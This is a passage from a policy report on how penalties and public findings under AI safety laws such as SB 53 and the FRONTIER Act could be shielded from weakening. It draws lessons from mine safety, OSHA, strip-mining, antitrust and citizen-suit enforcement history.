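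The four sitting members of the mine commission split evenly on whether to approve the deal, according to FMSHRC. William Althen and Michael Young wanted to approve it because it would finalize the commission's first major ruling on flagrant violations, which a federal court might otherwise overturn. They added that a large fine would deter less because the case was ten years old and the mine had stopped producing coal. Mary Lu Jordan and Robert Cohen replied that the company was giving up almost nothing, since the commission had already upheld the first fine unanimously. The company also had a long record of similar violations.

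Jordan and Cohen seem right that the exchange was lopsided, although the legal risk was real. The tie blocked the settlement. A minimum fine for flagrant violations would not have blocked it, because the deal removed the "flagrant" label that would have triggered the minimum. An AI law that set a high minimum fine for "knowing" violations would have the same weakness unless somebody also had to approve removing the word "knowing".

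#### A minimum that officials ignored

Congress had written a stricter minimum into the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, which covers environmental damage and public hazards from strip mines. Under the U.S. Code, an operator that fails to correct a violation in time "shall be assessed" at least $750 a day. Regulations limit this daily penalty to 30 days, so the minimum for the full 30 days is $22,500. Scall (1989) summarized the case law for a state official in *COALEX State Inquiry Report* and found that judges could not reduce the minimum, even for an operator that was unable to comply.

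The minimum fine was more binding on judges than on the officials who were supposed to impose it. For three years the Interior Department, which enforces the law, treated the fine as optional. A citizens' group sued, and Judge Parker (1982), in *Save Our Cumberland Mountains, Inc. v. Watt*, ordered the department to impose the fines and report to him every two months. By then the department had sent out fines for all but 97 of 1,196 orders. An appeals court reversed his ruling in 1984 because the group had sued in the wrong district, but by then the government had conceded that the department had to impose the fines.

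Some states had similar problems. GAO's *Surface Mining* (1987) found that Kentucky did not always impose mandatory fines and improperly reduced or eliminated others in negotiations and hearings. According to GAO, Kentucky agreed to corrective action as part of a settlement. So officials can ignore a law that says they "shall" impose a fine, but the word gives a court something definite to order. Without it, officials can usually defend inaction as a choice about priorities.

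#### Objections to minimums

Inspectors may avoid citing a violation if they think the minimum fine is too harsh. An official who believes that $600,000 is absurd for a report filed two hours late could decide that the incident wasn't "critical" and that no report was due. We can't measure how often this happens from the mine records, because they omit violations that inspectors never write up. The surviving share S would omit them too. A minimum that starts low and rises with each day of delay would reduce the temptation not to cite.

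Minimums also leave less room to settle. Suppose a developer faces a $1 million fine and thinks it has an even chance of losing in court. A trial would cost it $500,000 on average, plus legal fees, so it might settle for $500,000. A $600,000 minimum rules that out, and the developer will go to trial unless it expects to spend more than $100,000 on lawyers. Mine operators contested far more fines after 2006, when the minimums and the steeper points system were introduced, and the resulting backlog delayed both weak and strong cases.

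The third objection is that a rigid rule can keep a mistaken fine in place. Mistakes are common enough to matter. GAO examined 201 strip-mine violations in three states, and the states had decided that 18 never happened. But a law can set a minimum fine without protecting mistaken ones. The Mine Act applies its minimums only if the order survives review, and the Interior Department dropped some of its 97 remaining orders because the operator had complied. Cases are harder when the violation is real but the company has a good excuse. The strip-mine minimum made no exception for operators that couldn't comply. An AI law could reasonably include a narrow one, such as for a developer whose systems were down because of a cyberattack.

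### Caps on total discounts

A cap on the total discount limits the combined effect of reductions that may each look reasonable. The cap should be mandatory, because the 2010 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that OSHA staff mostly obeyed fixed limits on discounts for employer size but rarely used their discretion to restrict those discounts further.

Limiting the reduction of each fine to half its value would have raised the average per inspection in that audit from $3,499 to at least $5,321, an increase of at least 52 percent.

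Even with a cap on discounts, officials who wanted to be lenient could start from a lower amount. At OSHA, they could rate the likely injury as less severe. Under SB 53, the attorney general could ask for less because the law sets no starting amount, and a cap in California would do nothing until legislators added one. The cap would also have to count full waivers as discounts. The three states in GAO's study used their discretion to waive the fine for half of the 183 real violations in the sample.

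The main drawback of capping discounts is that a company that has already reached the cap gains nothing by offering more. A developer that had earned the full 40 percent discount by cooperating early might refuse to pay for an outside safety review. Legislators could reserve part of the discount for improvements that go beyond what the law requires.

### Fines tied to revenue

Neither OSHA nor MSHA ties its maximum fines to revenue. OSHA reduces fines for small employers but treats a company with 300 workers like one with 300,000. MSHA's points for size account for these differences somewhat better, but they too stop at a fixed maximum. The EU's limit of 3 percent of worldwide turnover grows with the company, but it doesn't set a minimum fine.

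A revenue-based minimum fine would be harder to shrink. At 0.1 percent of a year's revenue, it would be $500,000 for a developer with revenue of $500 million and $68 million for Anthropic at its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate. A company could try to avoid it by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. A law could prevent this by counting the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together, as the FRONTIER Act does when deciding which companies are large.

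But counting affiliates creates a fairness problem. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or online shopping would pay far more for a late report than a company that sells only AI, even if the incidents were equally dangerous. A percentage also makes little sense for minor paperwork errors. It would be more defensible to use a percentage for serious violations and a fixed minimum for the rest.

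### Automatic indexing to inflation

In 1990 Congress raised OSHA's maximum fines to $7,000 for a serious violation and $70,000 for a willful or repeated one, and they stayed there until 2016. Most other agencies had to adjust their fines for inflation. MSHA, for example, noted in its 2007 penalty rule that it had to review its fines at least every four years. Congress had exempted OSHA from this requirement. By 2016 prices had risen about 78 percent, so OSHA's maximum fines had lost 44 percent of their value without anyone voting to reduce them.

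Congress ended the exemption in a law enacted on November 2, 2015. The law required agencies to make one catch-up increase and then adjust their fines by January 15 every year. OSHA's maximums rose to $12,471 and $124,709 in 2016 and kept rising each year until 2025.

The 2015 law also helped minimum fines keep up with inflation. An older MSHA fact sheet shows that the maximum fine for flagrant violations had risen from $220,000 to $242,000 while the $2,000 and $4,000 minimums hadn't changed. The minimums began to rise only after the 2015 law.

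The government did not adjust penalties for inflation in 2026 because a shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price index. According to the Department of Labor, the law requires the October figure and allows no other method. In April 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget told every agency, in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, to keep using the 2025 amounts.

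Missing one annual inflation adjustment has little effect on fines. If inflation was 3 percent, the adjustment would have raised OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation by about $500. The 2027 adjustment may be a bigger problem, because the law compares each October's price index with the previous October's, and there is no index for October 2025. The Labor Department plans a "thorough review" of its penalties in 2027. Congress could prevent the problem from recurring by letting agencies use the nearest available month when October's index is missing.

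The shutdown affected every company equally, so the cancellation doesn't look like a favor to anyone. Still, a missing statistic was enough to stop an increase that was supposed to be automatic.

The 2015 law would presumably cover the FRONTIER Act's fines, but it doesn't apply to state laws, and SB 53's $1 million limit is a fixed amount. At 3 percent inflation, that limit would be worth about $464,000 in today's money after 26 years, the length of OSHA's freeze. Indexing it to inflation would prevent that loss, but the limit could still shrink relative to companies' revenue, which can rise much faster than prices.

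### Approval of settlements

The American Coal settlement over the flagrant label failed because section 110(k) required the mine commission's approval. The commission's tied vote kept the fine in place, which is an advantage of requiring approval. If the law had let the settlement take effect unless a majority objected, the same vote would have cut the second fine by 90 percent.

Requiring a judge to approve settlements works less well when judges are overloaded. Miller (2009), a mine safety judge, refused a settlement covering 12 citations and $104,464 in fines, but admitted that she had reluctantly approved several others with the same operator in the previous weeks because of the "enormous volume of cases pending". AI cases will be rare by comparison, so a judge should have time to read each one. But few judges could tell on their own whether a developer's promised safeguards justified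 a lower fine.

Judges also need discretion to approve sensible settlements. In FMSHRC (2020), the commission accepted a settlement that removed a violation's disputed flagrant status but left the judge's fines of $60,000 and $22,200 unchanged. The operator had gone bankrupt but had already paid those fines, so further litigation would have gained little.

An AI law should apply the rule to dismissals as well as settlements, because otherwise officials can avoid review by dropping the whole case. But prosecutors who discover that their evidence is wrong should be able to stop quickly, and a judge can't easily force them to argue a case they no longer believe in. A practical compromise would be to let prosecutors drop the case but require a public explanation, which the judge could reject if it didn't match the evidence.

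### Deadlines for decisions

Deadlines have little effect if nothing happens when officials miss them. In 2006 Congress gave the Labor Department until December 30 to issue new mine penalty rules. MSHA published them on March 22, 2007, 82 days late. Strip-mine officials also had 30 days to tell an operator how much it owed. They missed that deadline in *United States v. Log Mountain Mining Co* (1982), but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee held that the fines were still valid. That protected the public, since the opposite rule would have let an official cancel a fine by missing the deadline.

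The FRONTIER Act's deadline for emergency orders protects developers from orders that never end, but it also lets a reluctant commerce secretary end an order by doing nothing. When the secretary issues a provisional order to suspend a model, the developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days. The order lapses after 45 days unless the secretary has made it final. If the developer asks on the tenth day and the secretary decides more than five days late, the order will already have lapsed, and the secretary can't issue another without materially different facts.

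The opposite default would suit ordinary fines better. If a review body doesn't decide within a year, the finding could begin to count against the company in later cases, and the company could go straight to court. This would have kept OSHRC's empty seats from blocking appeals for more than three years. It isn't entirely fair to companies with a good defense, because a finding that no commissioner had reviewed would count against them, but they could take their case to court, which employers stuck at OSHRC can't do.

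### Escrow and bonds

The strip-mining law already requires an operator that wants to contest a fine to deposit the proposed amount in escrow with the government within 30 days. An operator that doesn't do so loses the right to contest. If the operator wins, regulations in the eCFR require the government to refund the money within 30 days, with interest at 6 percent or the Treasury's rate, whichever is higher. If the fine is increased, the operator has 15 days to pay the difference.

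Operators argued that this took their property without a fair hearing and shut them out of court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee disagreed in *Log Mountain*, noting that four other courts had already done so. It considered the operator's loss minor and the right to review adequate protection.

Escrow did not solve the problem of unpaid fines. The House Committee on Government Operations (1984) held a hearing on $150 million in strip-mine fines that the Interior Department had failed to collect. By mid-1986, Kentucky, Indiana and Colorado had not collected $84.8 million of the $89.8 million in fines they had imposed. GAO's *Civil Fines and Penalties Debt* (2001) found that federal officials were still collecting only 1 to 5 percent a year, depending on how the rate was calculated.

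Fines went unpaid mainly because the debtors had no money. Healthy companies usually corrected their violations before the daily fines built up, while failing companies neither corrected them nor paid. Escrow affects only companies that want to contest a fine, and a bankrupt operator can ignore the fine instead. A bond that the law required before a company started operating would work better against insolvency, because a bank or insurer would then owe the money.

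Leading AI developers can easily pay $1 million, so for them escrow would mainly remove the benefit of delay. Escrow would be much more burdensome under the FRONTIER Act. A developer accused of breaking the Act's rules for 90 days could have to deposit $90 million before any judge had heard the case, and one accused of ignoring an emergency order for the same period could have to deposit $900 million. Deposits that large make the objection about access to court serious, so a law should let the developer provide a bond or ask a judge to lower the deposit.

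Escrow also secures only the money. The finding still isn't final, so the agency must wait to use it against the company.

### A $1 million reporting violation under two designs

Suppose a large developer reports a critical safety incident three months late, and the law allows a fine of up to $1 million. The developer contests the case for four years and then settles. Under the first design, the attorney general can accept any amount. The second design has a $600,000 minimum, requires a judge to approve any settlement or dismissal, and makes the developer deposit the proposed fine at the start. All the shares below are assumptions chosen to show how the rules interact.

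| Stage | Discretionary design: share kept | Fine remaining | Protected design: share kept | Fine remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the attorney general seeks | 0.80 | $800,000 | 0.80 | $800,000 |
| Settlement | 0.50 | $400,000 | 0.75 | $600,000 |
| Risk that officials drop the case under pressure | 0.80 | $320,000 | 0.90 | $540,000 |
| Collection | 1.00 | $320,000 | 1.00 | $540,000 |
| **Surviving share S** | **0.32** | | **0.54** | |
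| Value after four years' delay, at 5 percent a year | 0.82 | $263,000 | 1.00 | $540,000 |

The fine is worth about twice as much under the protected design as under the discretionary one. Adding only the minimum to the discretionary design would raise the fine's value from $263,000 to $395,000, the largest part of the increase. Escrow would then raise it to $480,000, and judicial approval to $540,000. Approval matters more for the finding than for the fine, because the developer could negotiate the finding away under the discretionary design but would need a judge's consent to do so under the protected one.

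A mistaken accusation would cost a developer relatively little. The developer would get its $800,000 back with $192,000 in simple interest at 6 percent, and the minimum fine wouldn't apply because there was no violation. It would still have to pay its lawyers and wait four years to clear its name.

The protected design loses its advantage if the stricter rules make the attorney general much less willing to sue. With a 10 percent chance of a case, the expected penalty is about $26,000 under the discretionary design and $54,000 under the protected one. If the minimum and the extra court review reduced that chance below 4.9 percent, the protected design would deter less than the discretionary one, even though its fines would be harder to cut.

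## Sharing enforcement power and protecting the public finding

Minimum fines and settlement rules have no effect if the only official who can bring a case decides not to. Legislators can reduce that risk by letting someone else enforce the law too. They can also make a finding harder to erase by requiring that it be published, along with the reasons for any withdrawal.

A second enforcer can restore much of the expected penalty that political influence removes. In the earlier example, a company's expected penalty fell from $38,880 to $19,440 when it thought it had an even chance of getting a governor to cancel the fine. If another official took up 60 percent of the cancelled cases and won the same amount, the fine would survive 80 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and the expected penalty would rise to $31,104. But if the governor's side can settle in a way that binds the other official,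 the expected penalty falls back to $19,440.

### State attorneys general

States can sue under federal antitrust law without the Justice Department's permission. In May 2024 the department, 39 states and the District of Columbia sued Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, for monopolization. The department settled in March 2026, days into the trial, and let the company keep Ticketmaster. The department signed the deal on a Thursday but did not give the judge a copy until Monday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation Judge Orders Settlement Talks With States*.

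Six states joined the settlement. The other 33 and the District of Columbia continued the trial, and on April 15 the jury found for them on every claim, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*. The coalition included attorneys general from both parties, as Wilson Sonsini's *State Coalition Claims Victory in Live Nation Monopolization Trial* (2026) points out.

The jury found that fans had overpaid by $1.72 per ticket. Live Nation estimates that damages would be under $150 million before the law triples them, so the verdict could be worth up to $450 million, compared with a $280 million fund in the federal deal. The states will also ask the judge to break up the company. But Live Nation has asked him to overturn the verdict, and appeals could last into 2028, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*. So far the states have preserved the jury's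 finding but have not collected any money.

State cases can also fail. Paul, Weiss recalls that 14 states sued to block T-Mobile's merger with Sprint and lost in 2020. The Justice Department had accepted the merger with conditions.

The FRONTIER Act would give states a weaker position than antitrust law does. A federal antitrust settlement leaves the states' own claims intact. The bill, however, would pause a state's case during a federal one, and a federal settlement might end the state's case permanently. Congress could prevent that by adding a sentence saying that no federal settlement bars a state's claim.

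The Constitution's rules on presidential power do not stop a state from enforcing its own law. They might limit its enforcement of federal law, because the president can't dismiss a state attorney general, though states have enforced federal antitrust law for decades.

### Lawsuits by citizens and injured people

The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters for civil penalties, which go to the Treasury. The citizens can recover their legal fees. They must give 60 days' notice before suing, and they can't sue if the government brings its own case in that time, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Cases Seeking to Narrow Citizen Suit Enforcement*.

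A company can exploit the notice period by asking a friendly agency to sue it first. In April 1992 the environmental group Friends of the Earth warned Laidlaw, which ran a waste plant in South Carolina, that it planned to sue. Laidlaw's lawyers then wrote both the state's complaint against their client and the consent order that would settle it. After a state lawyer signed them, one of Laidlaw's lawyers paid the filing fee, filed the suit and took the consent order to a judge minutes later, according to South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Water and Wetlands*.

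In its settlement with the state, Laidlaw agreed to pay $100,000 and make "every effort" to comply. Friends of the Earth sued anyway, and a federal court let the suit proceed because the state had not "diligently prosecuted" its own case. The court found 489 violations of the plant's mercury limit, California Planning & Development Report recounts. The violations continued after the settlement, with the last in 1995.

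The FRONTIER Act has no comparable test, so a court would ask whether the federal case had ended in a binding resolution, not whether the Justice Department had pursued it seriously. Adding "diligently" would let a judge ignore a token settlement.

#### The constitutional challenge

In 2000, the Supreme Court upheld Friends of the Earth's right to seek penalties, but Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that such suits raised "difficult and fundamental" questions about executive power. Opponents now want the Court to answer those questions, according to Fortune (2026). In a Tennessee case, Pacific Legal Foundation's *TN Riverkeeper v. Luttrell PLF Memo in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that "private, unaccountable plaintiffs may not seek public remedies" because the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law.

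The Justice Department has also argued for executive control over citizen suits. If courts agree, the department could seek to dismiss suits that conflict with federal enforcement priorities or national security, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*. A president who wanted to protect an AI developer could easily cite either reason.

Earthjustice, whose lawyers bring many citizen suits, reports in *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* that courts have consistently upheld such suits since the 1970s. That may change after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning there supports those challenging the suits. A new federal AI law shouldn't rely on citizen suits as its only protection against political override.

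A state has more freedom, because the president's constitutional powers don't limit who may enforce state law in state courts. California already lets workers sue for some labor-law penalties and keep a share. It could do something similar for SB 53, which lets only the attorney general seek the penalty.

People who have suffered harm can also sue for compensation, and an agency can't settle their claims for them. But they can sue only after the harm, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly punish earlier failures, such as a missing report. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, so even if Congress let citizens sue, a group like the Midas Project might not be able to bring a case over a missing risk assessment.

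### Whistleblower suits

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower with evidence of fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf. The lawsuit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates. If the department declines to take over, the whistleblower can continue alone. Successful whistleblowers usually receive between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered.

The government can settle over a whistleblower's objection if a judge finds the terms fair. It can also drop the case, and in *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) the Supreme Court told judges to allow this in nearly all circumstances. Whistleblower suits therefore protect better against official neglect than against a determined effort to end a case. The government still has to go to court and give a reason, which Nevada did not have to do for The Boring Company.

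These suits also face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a Florida judge ruled them invalid because whistleblowers exercise government power without a proper appointment. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected that reasoning on September 1, 2026, but sent the case back for a decision on whether the suits take too much power from the president, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts, and Hockeimer, Legendy and colleagues (2026) note that three sitting Supreme Court justices have expressed strong doubts about the suits.

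Whistleblower suits would fit AI safety well because much of the evidence is inside the companies. If a developer hides an incident, an employee may be the only person who can prove it. But the reward would have to be large enough to justify risking a career. A whistleblower who received a quarter of SB 53's maximum fine would get $250,000, which may not tempt a well-paid researcher. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 90-day violation could cost a developer $90 million, and a quarter of that is $22.5 million.

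None of the AI laws described here offers such a share. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. DLA Piper reported that the federal draft of June 2026 would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists no anti-retaliation section in the July bill.

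### Referrals by outside auditors

An auditor without the power to bring a case can still make sure that an enforcer knows about one. US securities law has required financial auditors to do this since 1995. An auditor who finds signs of a serious illegal act must tell the company's management. If the company takes no proper action, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC.

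The FRONTIER Act would require the private assessors of the largest developers to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Under the June draft, assessors had to refer such risks to the federal and state attorneys general instead. The change is understandable, because only the secretary could order a developer to suspend a model. But it means a mandatory warning would go to an official whom the president can dismiss and who could ignore it without any state knowing. Requiring the assessor to send participating states a confidential copy would ensure that they knew of the warning.

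Referrals raise few constitutional problems because the auditor does not prosecute anyone. The weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the assessor, so the bill requires GAO to report every year on the assessors' independence from the AI industry.

| Second enforcer | If the government settles | Constitutional risk | Status in AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Antitrust claims survive, but FRONTIER Act claims might not | Low | California and New York enforce their own laws |
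| Citizens | Blocked only if the government prosecuted diligently | High for federal law | Cannot seek the penalties |
| Whistleblowers | A judge must find the terms fair, but the government can usually drop the case | High for federal law | No share of the penalty |
| Outside auditors | They have no case to lose | Low | Illinois requires audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require referrals |

### Keeping the finding on record

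#### Publication and written reasons

Nevada OSHA withdrew the Boring Company citations within a day, and the public learned about it almost six months later from a news investigation. If the agency had posted the citations online when it issued them, anyone could have seen their status change the next day.

A public register could list each citation as "proposed", "contested", "final" or "withdrawn". Officials would update the status but never delete the entry. California's AI safety law, SB 53, has no citations, so the state could instead require the attorney general to publish a short notice when the office sends a developer a formal accusation, and another when it closes the matter.

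A withdrawal should take effect only after a named official has signed and published the reasons. In Nevada, this would have forced the agency's lawyers to explain why they couldn't replace the willful charges with serious ones. They might have had a good answer, but they would have had to write it before reporters began asking questions.

Nevada has since adopted some of these rules. OSHA listed six new state policies, three of which took effect in July and August 2025 and covered inspection reports and worksheets. The other three, on withdrawals, case diaries and high-profile inspections, date from December 2025, a month after Fortune published its investigation. The state agency seems to have fixed its managers' record-keeping only after the publicity.

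#### Logs of political contacts

Congress created a form of contact log for antitrust cases in the Tunney Act of 1974. A company that settles a federal antitrust lawsuit must list its communications with the government about the deal, except those between its trial lawyers and the Justice Department. The public gets 60 days to comment, and a judge must find that the settlement serves the public interest. Congress passed the act after a scandal over the Nixon administration's 1971 settlement with the conglomerate ITT, which critics accused of offering to help pay for the Republican convention.

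The law has revealed contacts that would otherwise have stayed private. In June 2026, Live Nation told the court that its chief executive had spoken to President Trump about the lawsuit in February, shortly before the settlement. It said the two had not discussed "substantive terms" and that White House lawyers had joined some of the talks with the department (Neumeister, 2026, *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO*). The first list of contacts was incomplete, and in October the company amended it and confirmed that Trump had briefly appeared at a meeting (King, 2026, *Live Nation Amends Trump DOJ Settlement Disclosure*).

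Another case shows how little a company risks by leaving contacts out. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, a competitor in wireless networking, for $14 billion. The department's antitrust lawyers rejected HPE's settlement offers as inadequate. HPE, which had hired three well-connected advisers to lobby the administration, then appealed to more senior officials, who settled less than two weeks before trial. The department later fired two antitrust officials who had opposed HPE's terms.

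HPE's list of contacts omitted one of the three advisers, as well as meetings with the CIA's deputy director and a senior Defense Department official. The omissions came to light because 12 states and the District of Columbia joined the review and spent almost three months collecting documents and testimony. Judge Casey Pitts ruled that HPE should have disclosed the contacts with national security officials, and that the department should have disclosed the other remedies it had considered (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026).

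Pitts approved the settlement anyway. He found that the states had prevented any harm from the omissions by exposing them. He also reasoned that if he refused, the department might drop the case and get nothing. His second point is hard to rebut under the current law, but the first means that a company can hide a contact and lose nothing when someone finds it.

An AI law could fine companies for omissions from their disclosures and require officials to keep their own logs, so that outsiders could compare the two records. It should also cover cases that are dropped without a settlement. The Tunney Act applies only when the two sides ask a judge to approve a settlement, so a similar rule in Nevada would not have covered a withdrawal made without a settlement.

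#### Records that officials cannot delete

An agency can keep its case diary in a system that accepts new entries but never removes old ones, and records each entry's author and time. To make tampering visible, the software can give each entry a code calculated from its text and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The agency also has to send the latest code to an outside body every day, because otherwise an insider could alter an entry and recalculate all the codes.

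This would have preserved the Nevada diary entry about the meeting with the governor's office, which one person wrote and another deleted. Preservation can't help when nobody writes an entry, so contact logs also need a penalty for omissions.

#### A right to object

Workers have little power to stop OSHA from withdrawing a citation, as the union in *Cuyahoga Valley* found. Giving that power only to the company's own workers would have excluded the injured firefighters in the Nevada case, who worked for the county.

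A useful rule would require notice to everyone the violation injured, and to their families and unions, and give them perhaps 15 days to object before a withdrawal takes effect. An AI law would need to cover a broader group, because the people at risk from a model rarely work for its developer. That group could include state attorneys general and organizations that filed the original complaint.

Objectors also need access to evidence. In the HPE case, members of Congress, former officials and 20 attorneys general sent critical comments, which led to only modest changes in the settlement. The states learned what had happened only after the judge let them question witnesses.

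#### How the earlier cases would have changed

| Case | What would have exposed the events | What might have changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Boring Company, Nevada | A permanent diary and a log of the call to the governor's office | Another enforcer with power to bring serious charges |
| Amazon, Indiana | Logs of the governor's meetings and published reasons for deleting the citations | An objection by Phillip Terry's family before the agreement |
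| Meat plants | A log of the industry's contacts over the executive order | Another enforcer with power to bring broader charges |
| Martin County, Kentucky | A permanent copy of the original team's list of violations | Another enforcer with power to charge the violations that MSHA left out |

Federal OSHA reviewed the Nevada and Indiana cases, but its criticism did not restore any citations. A monitor that can only criticize adds information, but a second agency with its own enforcement power can also preserve the penalty. A register of citations would have shown nothing unusual at the meat plants, because any leniency there probably came before the citations were issued.

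### What these protections cost

A second enforcer makes settlements less valuable to companies. Live Nation settled with the Justice Department and still lost at trial to the states. A developer facing two enforcers might refuse to settle with either, or offer less because it expects another demand. Enforcers may also disagree about what the law requires, and one might approve a safeguard that another calls a violation. Courts can avoid double punishment by subtracting money the company has already paid, but they can't easily reconcile conflicting instructions from different enforcers.

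Private enforcers may choose cases for money instead of safety. In West Virginia, environmental groups are suing a graphite manufacturer for up to $68,445 in penalties per day for each violation, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *West Virginia manufacturer challenges private takeover of enforcement* (2026). Those penalties would go to the Treasury, but whistleblowers and their lawyers would keep a share. AI laws are vulnerable to this because they punish many paperwork failures, which are easy to prove and often harmless. Legislators could limit private suits to serious violations, such as hiding an incident or misleading the public about a known danger.

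Early publication can damage a company that did nothing wrong or did less than the agency alleged. In the Boring Company case, an online register would have announced three willful violations that federal reviewers later found unsupported. Johnson's study of OSHA press releases suggests that such news affects many other employers, so a mistaken announcement would affect them too. Agencies should have lawyers check a charge before publication and should label it as an allegation. If they withdraw the charge, they should publicize the withdrawal as widely as the original.

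AI findings can also contain dangerous details. A notice explaining exactly how a model's safeguards against biological weapons failed could help someone exploit the same flaw. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove security-sensitive material from their public reports. A similar exemption for findings should still require publishing the company's name, the rule it broke, the date and the outcome. A judge should be able to read the full version, because a company or an agency might use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing fact.

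The most serious objection is about democratic control. Voters may elect a president who promised lighter regulation, and unelected private plaintiffs could then keep enforcing the old priorities. The law firm Frantz Ward notes in *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks* that citizen suits often increase when agencies retreat. Supporters can reply that the plaintiffs enforce a law that Congress passed and can repeal. But Congress may have written a broad law assuming that officials would use judgment in enforcing it.

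This objection is much weaker against state attorneys general, because voters elect most of them. It hardly applies to publication rules, contact logs and permanent records, because elected leaders can still drop a case as long as they do so openly. Pitts held that complaints about how the government reached the HPE settlement belonged in separate legal or political action, and the states' evidence at least gave voters information for judging those complaints.
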